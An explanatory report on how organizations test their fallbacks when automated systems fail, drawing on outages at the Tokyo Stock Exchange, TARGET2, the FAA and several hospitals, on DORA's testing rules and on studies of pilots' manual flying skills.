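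In another incident, a faulty configuration change crashed many of Google's systems, including internal ones. The backup tools for reaching those systems worked, but Google concluded that its engineers needed to know them better and test them more often. Only a real outage revealed this gap, and nobody could say whether the engineers had forgotten the tools or never learned them properly.

### DiRT today

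Google still runs DiRT. *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (Niño, 2026) lists "removing people who might have knowledge or experience" among the things DiRT tests. In 2025, Pellerzi was planning the next round with about 20 reliability engineers. He describes DiRT as simulated and uses another name, ISON, for tests that actually switch equipment off, whereas Niño says DiRT includes real outages. Departments may use the terms differently.

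The engineers' everyday work is changing faster than the tests. Google says an AI agent now resolves minor incidents by itself and, for critical ones, proposes repairs that a human must approve. Matt Zelesko, who leads site reliability engineering at Google, expects his staff to be on call much less. When the interviewer in Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE* asked how they would keep their skills sharp, he said they should retain knowledge of the infrastructure, perhaps at a more abstract level, and that AI could help teach it to them. He did not mention testing whether they had retained it.

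Google requires its continuity plans to cover AI failures and requires its agents to have an automated or manual backup, so a future DiRT exercise could remove the agents as well as the experts. The company already tests the agents every night on recent real incidents and compares their answers with what human experts did. It has published no comparable test for the engineers, although it could use the same incidents to test them.

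## Failover in stock trading, payments and air traffic control

When Google simulated an earthquake, several teams tried to move their services onto office workstations that were also cut off in the simulation. Exchanges and payment systems have had similar trouble in real failures, because their fallbacks depended on equipment that had just broken.

At these organizations, manual capability means being able to move the work to a standby system, stop it safely if that fails, and start it again. Nobody there expects people to take over the main work. In 2020 the Tokyo Stock Exchange's trading system had capacity for more than 300 million order transactions, too many for clerks to match by hand.

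### How a failover test works

A bank might run its payments from a primary site and keep a standby site with the same software and a copy of the data. It sets targets for how long the service may be down (recovery time) and how much recent work may disappear (data loss). If the primary sends its data to the standby every ten seconds and handles 50 payments a second, a sudden failure could lose up to 500 payments.

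Suppose the bank rehearses the switch on a Saturday. Staff stop accepting payments, wait for the standby's copy to catch up, shut down the primary, start the service at the standby and connect customers to it. They check that the balances agree, send some payments, and move everything back on Sunday.

The rehearsal works smoothly partly because the primary is healthy enough to hand over. In a live fault, the primary may fail before sending its last data. It may also keep partly working, so that starting the standby would leave two systems processing the same payments. Somebody has to decide when to stop waiting for a repair, without knowing whether it will take five minutes or five hours. Staff didn't face that decision on the Saturday because the switch was scheduled in advance.

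### Tokyo, 1 October 2020

At 07:04 on 1 October 2020, a memory card failed in one of two shared disk devices at the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The exchange required the second device to take over within 30 seconds, but it did so only after 2 hours and 22 minutes, when engineers forced the switch. Japan Exchange Group's *Investigation Report* (2020), by a committee of the company's outside directors, traces the delay to a single setting.

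The two devices constantly exchanged signals to show that they were working. If one device's signals stopped, the other was supposed to take over 15 seconds later. A failing device could also send a warning, and the setting determined whether the other device would take over immediately in response. The exchange had left this setting off. According to the manual from Fujitsu, which built and maintained the trading system, that prevented only the immediate takeover, not the one after 15 seconds.

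The manual correctly described an older model. In newer models, if the setting was off and the warning arrived before the signals stopped, the second device did not take over. The manufacturer had changed this behaviour but had not recorded the change in the specification Fujitsu used to write its manual.

The exchange and Fujitsu had tested the takeover before the system went live in November 2019. They cut the signals between the devices, operations continued, and they concluded the design was correct. But a device with a broken memory card sends its warning before it stops signalling, and their test did not reproduce that sequence. Fujitsu had once tested the warning on a real machine, but only with the setting on, by then the factory default. One of Netflix's experiments had missed a later failure for the same reason.

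Engineers began trying to force the failover at 08:16. They tried to cut power to the first device and then to transfer control to the second, but both attempts failed. They managed to block communication between the devices, but this did not trigger a takeover because the first had already gone down. Staff were preparing to pull out cables in the server room when a command from Fujitsu's product manager, with some options added, worked at 09:26.

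Nobody had prepared these commands because everyone assumed the automatic takeover would work. The engineers were skilled enough to find the answer, but it took them 70 minutes. With a written procedure and some practice, they might have finished before the market opened at 09:00.

### A market that could not stop or restart

Meanwhile, the exchange had begun accepting orders at 08:00, as usual. It had three ways to suspend trading, including an emergency method for when the normal ones were unavailable, but all three needed the broken disk device, so at 08:54 staff cut the network connection to the brokers instead.

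This kept new orders out but did not stop the trading system, which at 09:00 began matching the orders it already held and published the results for about a minute. The exchange declared these trades invalid, but it could no longer reopen cleanly. Reconnecting the brokers would send them notices of the invalid trades. Restarting the system would erase the orders, but the brokers' own systems would still show them as sent, and many would be unable to resend them.

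Staff asked brokers and their software suppliers whether they could cope with a restart. Those who said yes were all overseas firms and accounted for about 38 percent of trading by value, below the 50 percent in the exchange's contingency plan. One supplier to many smaller brokers said it had never tested a restart. The exchange hadn't either, even in its test environment. At 11:45, more than two hours after the standby device had started working, the exchange announced that trading would stay closed all day.

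The committee considered that decision reasonable in the circumstances but criticized the lack of preparation. It also thought the exchange had taken its slogan, "Never Stop", too far. Staff had treated the 08:00 and 09:00 starts as fixed, which left them with orders they could neither process nor return.

The exchange corrected the setting within days, after confirming on real equipment that the takeover would work. It had Fujitsu check the other settings and began developing a way to suspend trading that did not use the disk devices. It also planned to hold takeover drills by January 2021 and regular drills with brokers in reopening the market after a restart. The joint drills matter most, because even if the exchange's own engineers passed every test, trading could not resume unless brokers were ready too. Umekawa (2020) reported for Reuters that the exchange's president resigned on the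 day the committee published its report.

### The euro payment system, 23 October 2020

Three weeks after the Tokyo failure, TARGET2, the system that euro-area banks used for large payments, stopped for most of a Friday afternoon and evening. It handled an average of €1.8 trillion a day. It appeared to have several fallbacks, with two sites in each of two regions and a separate contingency system for critical payments.

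Settlement stopped at about 14:40. The ECB's *TARGET Annual Report 2020* says that neither the second site in the same region nor the contingency system was usable. Operators began moving the service to the other region at about 20:30. The move took two hours, and payment messages did not fully resume until about 01:20. Staff kept the business day open until 03:30 on Saturday to clear the queue.

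The cause was a software defect in a network device, triggered by maintenance work during business hours. BTW Media gives more detail in an analysis that draws on the consultancy Deloitte's independent review. Engineers preparing for a weekend upgrade added a setting that had already worked on six of eight devices. On the others, it destabilised the network that both sites in the region depended on. The device's manufacturer had known about the defect since May, but the manuals and release notes available to the operators did not mention it. The operators had no realistic test environment for network changes, so the first full test took place on the live system.

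Their failover tests had not prepared them for this. According to BTW Media, the tests were tied to site rotations, and the operators ran none between the 2019 and 2020 rotations. The tests also tended to cover individual components, and the primary and secondary sites were not always identical. The ECB says that its staff first carried out the emergency switch within a region in August 2020 and between regions that October, although TARGET2 had been running since 2007.

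The August switch followed a mistake in which staff worked almost simultaneously on power supplies that were supposed to back each other up. The switch took about an hour, but the second site then had its own problems, and some functions stayed down until late evening. Even a successful switch in August would have been little evidence of how failover would work in October, because the October fault affected both sites.

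Systemically important payment systems had a recovery target of two hours. The crisis managers held their first call 35 minutes after the failure and knew by 16:30 that the contingency system was unavailable. They still spent another four hours trying to recover within the region, and no rule set a deadline for giving up. Moving to the other region took two hours, so they could have met the target only by ordering the move almost immediately, before they understood the fault. A test that timed only the move would not have counted the nearly six hours before anyone ordered it.

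Even after the service came back, some banks could not resend the payments it had rejected, because their own systems lacked the function or had closed for the night. More than 900 payments, worth about €12 billion in total, had been rejected. Tokyo's brokers had the same difficulty with their orders. In both cases the operator restored its own system before the people and software connected to it were ready.

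Deloitte made 18 recommendations, which the Eurosystem, the central banks responsible for TARGET2, promised to implement (ECB, 2021). One was to redesign how the ECB manages crises, Euronews (2021) reported. By July 2025 only one of the 155 resulting actions remained open, BTW Media says, and during a separate outage that year the contingency system settled payments. Those payments are better evidence than the number of closed actions, because they show that the fallback worked in a real outage.

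### The US ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, another network change during working hours led the US government to order a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. At about 3:30pm Eastern time, instability spread through 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). Traffic did not resume until 8:15pm. It was only the second nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001 (PBS News, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover*, 2026).

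L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible. It had recently moved one connection from copper wire to fibre, which made the problem worse and flooded the network with messages. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the technology company HPE disputes the blame, and EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person who told The Washington Post that investigators had made no final determination of the cause.

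The work took place at a remote site in Arkansas. Silverman (2026) explains in *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* that the FAA usually works on major sites overnight but allowed daytime work at remote ones because it considered the risk low. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said similar work had gone well thousands of times. A similar problem had appeared in Amarillo, Texas, where staff had completed the same kind of change weeks earlier. Afterwards, the FAA switched off the broadcasting function on 69 routers as a precaution.

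It is harder to tell whether the backups worked. Airways Magazine's *Explained* reports that Duffy described unstable radar information and communications but said the FAA had not lost all of either. The halt was a precaution, and the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page also says the agency acted "out of an abundance of caution". So some equipment kept working, but that does not show that a backup took over from the equipment that failed. The day after the outage, the magazine said questions about the backup systems remained open.

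The network carries voice as well as radar, weather and flight data. A controller who distrusts the radar picture might phone a colleague at a neighbouring centre, but the call could depend on the same faulty network. A drill that removed only the radar data would not reveal this dependence.

### The Microsoft outage and the telephone

Many companies had already lost some of their usual ways of communicating that week in an outage of Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and Teams. Officials saw no sign that the outage was linked to the ground stop, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026).

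*When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* (Kerner, 2026) reports that some companies kept in touch with affected customers and partners by telephone. The outage also disrupted businesses that were not Microsoft customers, presumably because the people they needed to reach were. Such a business could pass every failover test of its own systems and still get no replies to its emails.

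The telephone can serve as a manual fallback, but it is slow. If a sales office normally sends 600 emails a day and each call takes five minutes, replacing a day's emails with calls would take 50 hours. The office would have to know which 50 or 60 customers to call first, have their numbers stored outside Outlook, and have telephones that do not run through Teams.

### Stopping safely and continuing by hand

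These companies continued some of their work by hand, whereas the FAA mainly stopped taking on more. During a ground stop, controllers still have to guide the aircraft already in the air, but the number falls as flights land, so they need only enough skill and equipment to handle shrinking traffic for a few hours. To keep flights departing normally, they would have to handle a normal Friday evening's traffic with unreliable information, and the events of 13 November don't show that they could.

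Stopping was probably the right choice, but the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, The Straits Times reports. An organization that plans to stop should therefore test how long it can tolerate being stopped and how it will restart. TARGET2's operators stopped fairly safely, since payments waited in a queue and staff extended the day to process them. Tokyo's exchange had no orderly way to stop, so it stayed closed after the equipment was working again.

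Safe stopping is a poor fallback for work that cannot wait, which is why hospitals write downtime procedures for treating patients without their electronic records. It also does not help with problems that last for months, such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

### What EU law requires firms to test

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers both short outages and the permanent loss of a supplier. It has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, stock exchanges and many other financial firms, but not to payment systems run by central banks, such as TARGET2's successor.

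Article 11 requires all but the smallest firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantial changes to systems that support critical or important functions. The tests must cover cyberattacks and switches from primary to standby systems. Firms must also test their crisis communication plans. Under Article 12, they set recovery-time and data-loss targets for each function, and when they restore backups on their own systems, they must use systems physically and logically separate from the original. Under a supplementary regulation from 2024, the tests should check whether staff, as well as systems, can respond adequately.

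Tokyo's exchange could have complied with much of this and still failed. Its engineers had tested a switchover, but not the kind that a broken memory card would require. Firms that take the rule about staff seriously, however, would ask what their engineers will do when the automatic switchover fails.

Under Article 28, a firm that uses technology services to support critical or important functions must be able to end the contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. The exit plan must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically".

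This is close to a legal definition of reversible delegation. In a failover test, the same supplier usually provides the same software at another site and its staff remain available to fix problems, whereas an exit test removes the supplier. The insurer from the first section, whose software settles 4,000 claims a day, could pass a failover test by settling all 4,000 at the second site. If it had to leave the software company without a replacement, its three assessors could settle 120 a day.

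An exit plan can still leave a firm with no manual capability, because the law accepts switching to another supplier as the alternative. A bank that uses one company's AI model could plan to move to a rival's without any employee relearning the work. The plan would show that the bank can change suppliers, but not that its employees could take over the work.

DORA also sets no single deadline for an exit. Article 30 requires contracts for these important services to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service. This prevents a gap only if the period is at least as long as the rebuild. If the insurer needs 18 months to hire and train assessors and its contract gives it 12, it will be short of staff for six months. A supplier that collapses may not provide any transition.

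### How realistic exit tests are

The word "sufficiently" weakens the requirement. Continuity plans must be tested every year, but Article 28 does not say how often or how a firm should test an exit plan. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing use nearly the same phrase, and their example of a test is an analysis of the cost, impact, resources and time involved in moving to another provider. A firm could do that in a spreadsheet, which would count as a document review in the earlier table of tests.

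Firms have little reason to publish their exit tests, so there is not much public evidence of anything more realistic. Real exits can reveal problems that a calculation misses. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers from systems it rented from its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform from its owner at the time, the Spanish bank Sabadell. TSB had had years to prepare, and Lloyds was still in business. The data moved successfully, but the platform failed immediately and many customers could not use their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December, and UK regulators later fined it £48.65 million.

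The FAA's move to fibre is also an exit, which Duffy said the telecommunications provider had forced by withdrawing the copper connection. The FAA had converted about 70 percent of its copper connections by mid-November, according to Silverman, and one of these conversions set off the ground stop. The US Government Accountability Office had warned in September that the FAA was managing 11,389 project schedules in its wider modernization without combining them, which could disrupt air traffic. An exit plan that covered only the old network and the finished new one would omit the period when both have to work together.

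A firm can run a better test while still using its supplier. It could export the data from one day's completed work and have the proposed replacement process it without help from the supplier's staff. If the firm plans to bring the work in-house, its own employees would process it. The firm would then compare the results with the originals, count the mistakes and measure how much got done. The insurer could try this with 200 old claims and find out in a week whether its three assessors can still settle 40 a day.

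## Hospitals without electronic records: drills and real outages

A hospital that loses its computers can postpone hip replacements but not births, so it cannot close for the day as the Tokyo exchange could. It has to do much of its work by hand, following a written method called a *downtime procedure*. ASPR TRACIE, a US government service that advises on health emergencies, says in its guidance *Information Technology Failures/Cyber Incidents* that most hospitals lack adequate plans for running safely without their major systems.

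### What the procedure replaces

Normally a doctor orders a blood test on a screen, and the result goes straight from the laboratory's machine into the patient's electronic record. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened at a 300-bed US hospital after a 2016 attack with ransomware, which locks an organization's files until it pays. The machines could still analyse blood, but staff had to run them disconnected from the network and copy each order and result by hand. They then checked every printed report for dangerous values, told the doctor about those directly, and sent the other results in batches by fax or on foot.

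So the manual work in this laboratory was mostly clerical. Machines still measured potassium, but staff had to spot any alarming result in the printouts.

Records are harder to replace, because the information itself is missing. Most hospital systems keep a copy that staff can consult during an outage. The copy stops updating when the system fails, so it becomes less useful every hour. ASPR TRACIE suggests copying the key facts onto paper if the outage is likely to last six hours or more.

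Ransomware can make the copy unavailable too. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in October 2021 that locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe, a 546-bed hospital in Israel. Staff didn't know which patients were on their wards or who had appointments, and the outpatient clinics treated whoever turned up. The hospital handed out laptops with mobile internet so doctors could look up patients' histories in a national database.

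Doctors need printed order forms designed for their own department. ASPR TRACIE suggests that whoever creates a new set of electronic orders, such as one for a diabetic emergency, should write the paper version at the same time. It warns that screenshots of the ordering pages are not enough.

Electronic ordering also supplies standard doses and checks prescriptions, and programmed pumps control how fast a drug enters a vein. Without a pump, a nurse may have to set the drip by counting drops. For example, to give a litre of fluid over eight hours through tubing that makes 20 drops per millilitre, she needs 20,000 drops in 480 minutes, or about 42 a minute. She adjusts a clamp until she counts ten or eleven drops in 15 seconds. This calculation is easy in a classroom but harder when several patients are waiting and there is no software to catch mistakes. ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital Downtime Operations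 Checklist* recommends giving staff cards that explain how to count drips and even how to take vital signs.

When staff cannot reliably replace a check, they can do less of the risky work that depends on it. Hillel Yaffe had lost its records of patients' blood types, and staff feared that someone would mislabel a sample, so the hospital cut transfusions to a minimum and sent many patients who might need one elsewhere. Births had to continue, so two midwives verified each newborn's identity and wrote the labels by hand.

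### Staff who never learned to work on paper

Many hospital staff never learned to work on paper, whereas Bainbridge worried about operators forgetting a skill. ASPR TRACIE notes that a growing number of clinicians have never used paper records, and that some may never have calculated a drip rate. Scott MacLean, board chair of an American association of hospital IT executives, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Return-to-paper playbook* that he regularly hears about doctors who don't know how to write a paper order.

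Jo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications*, surveyed staff at Severance Hospital in Seoul after a planned outage. Of the 93 who replied, 59 had never written or carried out a prescription by hand. Only 11 thought they could always do it without guidelines, while 74 thought they could with guidelines and 8 thought they couldn't do it at all. These answers measure confidence, since nobody asked the staff to write a prescription. Two-thirds of the people invited did not reply.

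Some staff may be unable to work on paper even soon after a hospital goes digital. Dave, Boorman and Walker (2020), in *Management of a critical downtime event involving integrated electronic health record*, interviewed nine employees of a 700-bed Australian hospital about a six-day outage in May 2017. One nurse recalled colleagues who were baffled by paper because they had only ever worked in a digital system. The hospital had finished introducing its full electronic system just two months before the outage, so most of its staff had presumably used paper not long before. A hospital that went digital ten years ago would probably have many more staff who had never worked on paper.

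Older colleagues can fill the gap for a while. Nurses at the American hospital told Larsen and colleagues that they had received no formal downtime training and relied on senior nurses who had worked before electronic records. The senior nurses became overloaded because they had to coach younger staff while looking after their own patients. ASPR TRACIE suggests that retired nurses and clerks could help write the procedures and come back during an outage. This is a sensible stopgap, but it relies on a generation that isn't being replaced, and newcomers may have to learn the method during an outage.

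Working without test results takes a different skill from filling in forms. In 2016, a large English teaching hospital lost electronic access to its laboratory service for three weeks. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 staff there for *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*. The consultants, the most senior doctors, were largely untroubled by the lack of routine blood tests. Several had trained when doctors ordered fewer tests, and they went back to examining patients and relying on their medical histories.

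Junior doctors found it much harder to work without electronic records. Without a patient's earlier results, they could not tell whether a poor kidney test result was new or normal for that person. One junior doctor thought some patients had probably received intravenous fluids they didn't need.

The consultants may have had a skill the juniors lacked. But consultants also have the authority to decide that a test is unnecessary, and the juniors said that some consultants were much more cautious than others. Nobody compared the two groups' decisions, so some of the difference may be due to seniority or self-assurance.

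### How much slower the work became

Larsen and colleagues compared how long laboratory tests took during the 2016 attack and during the same period a year earlier. The hospital had no computer systems for about 48 hours and regained them gradually over the next 48. Tests took 20 minutes longer on average, a 62 percent increase. Magnesium tests took 173 percent longer. Four of the 15 kinds of test appeared faster, but there were too few samples to draw a conclusion.

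The true delay was almost certainly longer. The procedure required staff to record when they reported each result, but they rarely did, so the 62 percent covers only the time from a sample's arrival in the laboratory to the end of the analysis. It leaves out the reading, sorting and delivery that staff now did by hand. Interviewees remembered delays of several hours.

More skill would not have solved this. The laboratory could process about 6,000 tests an hour, and normally only 15 percent of them, or 900, needed manual work. With paper records, all 6,000 would need it, nearly seven times as many. Larsen and colleagues conclude that no hospital could staff a laboratory for that. Doctors and nurses outside the laboratory did not realize how much of its work had become manual and kept ordering tests as usual.

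The English hospital told staff to request only urgent tests. Its laboratory service normally handled about 2,000 samples a day and had depended on computers for 30 years. Even with fewer requests, patients in one unit waited six to eight hours for results that usually took up to two. The hospital had no agreed crisis plan, and managers had to write one while doing their normal jobs.

In November 2017, the record system shared by three Swedish emergency departments broke down after a planned 44-hour update, bringing the total downtime to 96 hours. Because the failure affected all three departments at once, it allows a rough comparison between fallbacks. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) uses workload measurements that were already being collected there for another purpose.

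The department in Linköping tracked its patients on a separate digital list and brought in an extra doctor, nurse and nursing assistant. Patients' median stay rose by 19 minutes. Motala used a whiteboard and an extra doctor to assess new arrivals, and the median stay barely changed. Norrköping had nothing to replace the electronic list of patients and added one trainee doctor during the day. Its median stay rose by 76 minutes. The average number of patients for its 29 beds rose from about 21 to about 46, or from 0.71 to 1.59 per bed, although no more people were arriving than before.

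The whiteboard may not explain the normal waiting times. Motala's department is small and compact, so staff could see most of their patients anyway, and Wretborn and colleagues say that their study cannot establish causes. Staff also worked harder to keep waiting times normal. They rated their workload as high in 41 percent of assessments during the downtime, compared with 23 percent at other times. People can probably sustain that for four days, but they may not be able to for four weeks.

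Hillel Yaffe needed eight weeks to recover completely. It performed an average of 143 operations a week in that period, compared with 243 in the same weeks of 2019, and filled 64 percent of its beds instead of 83 percent. The numbers of births and heart catheterizations hardly changed. Ambulances took patients to other hospitals, and news outlets told people to go elsewhere.

The fallback therefore included the neighbouring hospitals, which may not always be available. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 39 computer failures that disrupted emergency care in the Netherlands over 20 years. In 44 percent of them, several hospital sites lost their systems at once.

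### Missing procedures and unrecorded harm

Dave and colleagues cite a review of safety reports from several American facilities that found 76 incidents connected with record-system downtime. About half involved laboratory tests. In 35 of the 76 reports (46 percent), the downtime procedure was missing or staff had not followed it.

People file safety reports when something has gone wrong, so the 46 percent figure is not the share of all outages that staff mishandle. In 21 incidents (28 percent), staff carried out the procedure successfully and there was still a safety problem. A drill that checks only whether people follow the steps would count those incidents as passes.

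Staff may also follow only part of a procedure. Several people told Larsen and colleagues that some co-workers knew only half the steps and made up something close enough for the rest. This caused more trouble when the next shift took over and had to work out what they had done.

Claims that an outage harmed nobody need some caution. The English hospital reviewed its incident reports and found no harm. But a consultant pathologist described a patient who received unnecessary treatment while the laboratory was without the software that normally checks samples. The patient was unhurt. Staff at the Australian hospital also said no patient came to harm, but Dave and colleagues relied on interviews and did not examine clinical data.

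*Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review of research on these systems, reports one comparison of outcomes among surgical patients. Those affected by downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and stayed in hospital 4% longer afterwards. These effects are modest, but if every operation ran 10% longer, a full day's schedule would soon be disrupted.

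### Exercises with simulated patients

Exercises have produced much better results. *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation* (Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated cyberattack on an intensive care unit at the University of California San Diego. One doctor had to treat four patients, played by three mannequins and an actor, after losing access to records, laboratory results, scans and the usual means of calling colleagues.

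The first patient was bleeding internally after surgery. The doctor was supposed to find the bleeding with a bedside ultrasound, give blood of a type safe for almost anyone, and persuade a surgeon to operate without any other scan. The second patient needed dialysis, but the record of his usual treatment was unavailable. The third had a diabetic emergency, and treating it lowers potassium in the blood. The fall went unnoticed because the laboratory could not report his potassium level, so his heart stopped and the doctor had to work out why. The fourth needed a breathing tube, and her nurse couldn't page anyone else to insert it.

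The only doctor tested, an intensive care specialist who had already worked through a real ransomware attack, managed all four with little prompting. Marsh-Armstrong and colleagues present the test as a demonstration that such a simulation is feasible. It was not meant to show how most doctors would cope, and a junior doctor who has always had potassium results to work from would be a more informative subject.

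In July 2024, Bae and colleagues ran an exercise at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea with 60 participants, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and clerks. The participants sat in a computer room and guided seven imaginary outpatients through a virtual copy of the hospital, from registration to payment. All seven completed their visits in 26 to 47 minutes, and every bill was correct.

These were favourable conditions. The participants had attended two training sessions, and all had taken part in the previous year's exercise. The hospital usually sees about 3,500 outpatients a day, 500 times as many as in the exercise. The scenario removed the record and ordering systems but left the network and internal messaging working, so staff could order drugs through an emergency program. They did not have to use paper, so the perfect score does little to show whether they could.

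The exercise also produced "readiness" scores of 70 and 90 percent, which were the facilitators' ratings of the virtual hospital and the emergency program, not of the staff. In a survey afterwards, "realism" was one of the words participants used most often, but an exercise can feel realistic even if the work is easier than it would be in an outage.

Johns Hopkins Medicine, a large American hospital group, ran a broader test, a simulated cyberattack with 600 participants and more than 40 command centres, according to its article *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage*. Participants had more than four months to prepare. Managers had to decide whether clinics could still see patients safely on the third day without records, as unseen test results piled up. The exercise showed that one hospital needed a list of its doctors' mobile numbers and that staff wanted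 more practice with walkie-talkies.

The drill's director called it a "tremendous success". It may have been one as a test of planning and communication, but the published account contains no measurements of how quickly or accurately anyone treated patients on paper. Suncoast Health simulated 48 hours of downtime. Digital Health Insights' *Would your hospital survive 48 hours without Epic?* (2026) announced that Suncoast executives would present the results at an online event, but gave no figures.

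In nearly all these exercises, staff were told that the system was down. Bae and colleagues cite an exception, a German simulation in which twenty intensive care nurses each looked after three patients while a simulated attacker altered the readings on their monitors. Only about 60 percent noticed anything wrong with the equipment. The other nurses would have had no reason to start a downtime procedure, however well they knew it.

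### Ninety minutes at night and three weeks on paper

Hospitals also take their systems down for maintenance, and these planned outages can serve as drills with real patients. Severance Hospital in Seoul switched off its system for 90 minutes in August 2023, starting at 2am on a Sunday. It had 1,936 inpatients, but its doctors issued only 22 orders. Staff used an emergency program inside Microsoft Teams and completed each order in just under 19 minutes on average. They could still read existing records.

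| Event | Notice | Length | Workload | What staff lost | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, planned downtime | Announced, with training | 90 minutes at night | 22 orders | Main system; old records still readable | 19 minutes per order |
| San Diego, simulation | Doctor knew it was a simulation | One session | 4 simulated patients | Records, results, scans, communications | One doctor managed all four |
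| Yongin, virtual exercise | Two training sessions | Under an hour per patient | 7 simulated outpatients | Records and orders; network still working | All seven visits completed |
| US hospital, ransomware | None | About 4 days | 300-bed hospital | All computer systems at first | Tests at least 62 percent slower |
| Sweden, failed update | Update announced, breakdown not | 96 hours | Three emergency departments | Shared record system | Median stay up by 0 to 76 minutes |
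| England, laboratory failure | None | 3 weeks | Normally 2,000 samples a day | Electronic laboratory results | Waits of 6 to 8 hours in one unit |
| Israel, ransomware | None | 8 weeks to full recovery | 546-bed hospital | All computer systems | 41 percent fewer operations |

The difference in workload matters most. Suppose a laboratory can handle 60 samples an hour on paper and receives 20 an hour in the middle of the night. A 90-minute test at that time would produce no backlog. Over a full day, however, the laboratory receives 2,000 samples and can handle only 1,440, so a real outage would leave 560 more samples waiting each day, or nearly 12,000 after three weeks. Even with staff as competent as they were during the test, the hospital would have to cut its requests by 28 percent for the laboratory to keep up.

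Other problems appear only after several days. ASPR TRACIE advises hospitals to keep enough paper forms for 48 hours, which is plenty for a maintenance window. The Australian hospital ran short of charts during its six-day outage, and the medication lists staff were using as a backup were about to expire. Singing River, an American hospital group, was offline for 13 days after a cyberattack. In Becker's Hospital Review's *CNOs share post-cyberattack lessons*, one of its nursing leaders recalled having to rush to an office supply store for paper, pens and binders.

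Afterwards, staff have to enter the paper records into the computer. After the Australian outage, a doctor copied each patient's medication into the electronic record, a pharmacist checked it, and the team told the patient's nurse that the record was digital again. Patients were at risk of being given a drug twice, because the last dose might be recorded only on paper. The transfer took two days of intensive work. After the 90 minutes in Seoul, staff had 22 orders to re-enter.

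The Australian hospital had scheduled a downtime every three months, always at night to avoid disrupting care, so staff who seldom worked nights could have missed them all. Dave and colleagues suspect that these downtimes had not prepared staff adequately, and some interviewees wanted to practise during working hours.

The Seoul test also depended on Teams. The emergency program suited planned maintenance, and most of the staff surveyed found it helpful. But ransomware that locked the hospital's computers would have made it unreachable, and an outage at Microsoft might have done the same. Staff would then have needed the paper method, which most of them had never used.

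### Whether drilling helps in a real outage

No study seems to show that hospitals that drill do better in real outages. The 2016 ransomware attack comes close to a natural experiment, because the laboratory had taken part in some drills without its computers and the emergency department had held no comprehensive ones. But Larsen and colleagues had no comparable measurements for the emergency department. Despite its drills, the laboratory was at least 62 percent slower, although it might have done worse without them.

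Some evidence suggests that practice and preparation help. Bae and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which hospital pharmacy staff completed 69 percent of their tasks in one disaster exercise and 84 percent after training, though this shows improvement only in exercises. Wretborn and colleagues think that the Swedish departments benefited from having just used their backup routines during the planned update, and that an unprepared department might have fared worse. Some of the Australian staff also credited their preparation for the calm response.

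Experience of a short outage may not prepare a hospital for a long one. Singing River had been through a smaller outage in 2018 and was still unprepared for one that lasted 13 days. Boston Children's Hospital did benefit from a prolonged outage. It improved its forms and instructions afterward, and its planned downtimes have since gone better, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Coping With a Prolonged EHR Downtime*.

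Better evidence would require timings from real outages, but hospitals normally get their timings from the electronic system that has failed. Larsen and colleagues tried to study a second hospital, but its paper records were too incomplete to use. Wretborn and colleagues could measure workload in Sweden because they were already handing out paper questionnaires, but the department in Norrköping was too busy to fill them in and returned none.

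## Airline pilots and resuscitation teams: announced and unannounced tests

Hospitals tend to lose their measurements when their computers fail, but a flight simulator records every movement of the controls throughout an emergency. Researchers can also give pilots the same emergency twice, once with a warning and once without, and compare the results. Most hospital exercises began with an announcement that the system was down, and the simulator experiments suggest how much more capable such a warning can make participants appear.

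### What pilots lose under automation

Airline pilots use automation for about 90 percent of their flight time, according to an FAA estimate in AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016). Their manual flying suffers, as Bainbridge's argument implies it should, but some parts suffer much more than others.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of 16 volunteers who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. They averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. All had once trained to fly using only the basic instruments, without an autopilot or a flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer). Only two still practised this even occasionally. None practised navigating by radio beacons, because a flight management computer now follows the route for them.

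The pilots flew into an airport that was new to most of them, with different parts of the automation switched off. A co-pilot working for the researchers carried out the pilots' requests but gave no advice.

The pilots could still steer by hand. Flying towards the airport on basic instruments, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference small enough to be chance. The flight director did not always help. After an abandoned landing, pilots steering by hand missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with it on, compared with 2 of 32 with it off. Most pilots who practised hand flying kept the flight director on, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this maintains their instrument-reading skills.

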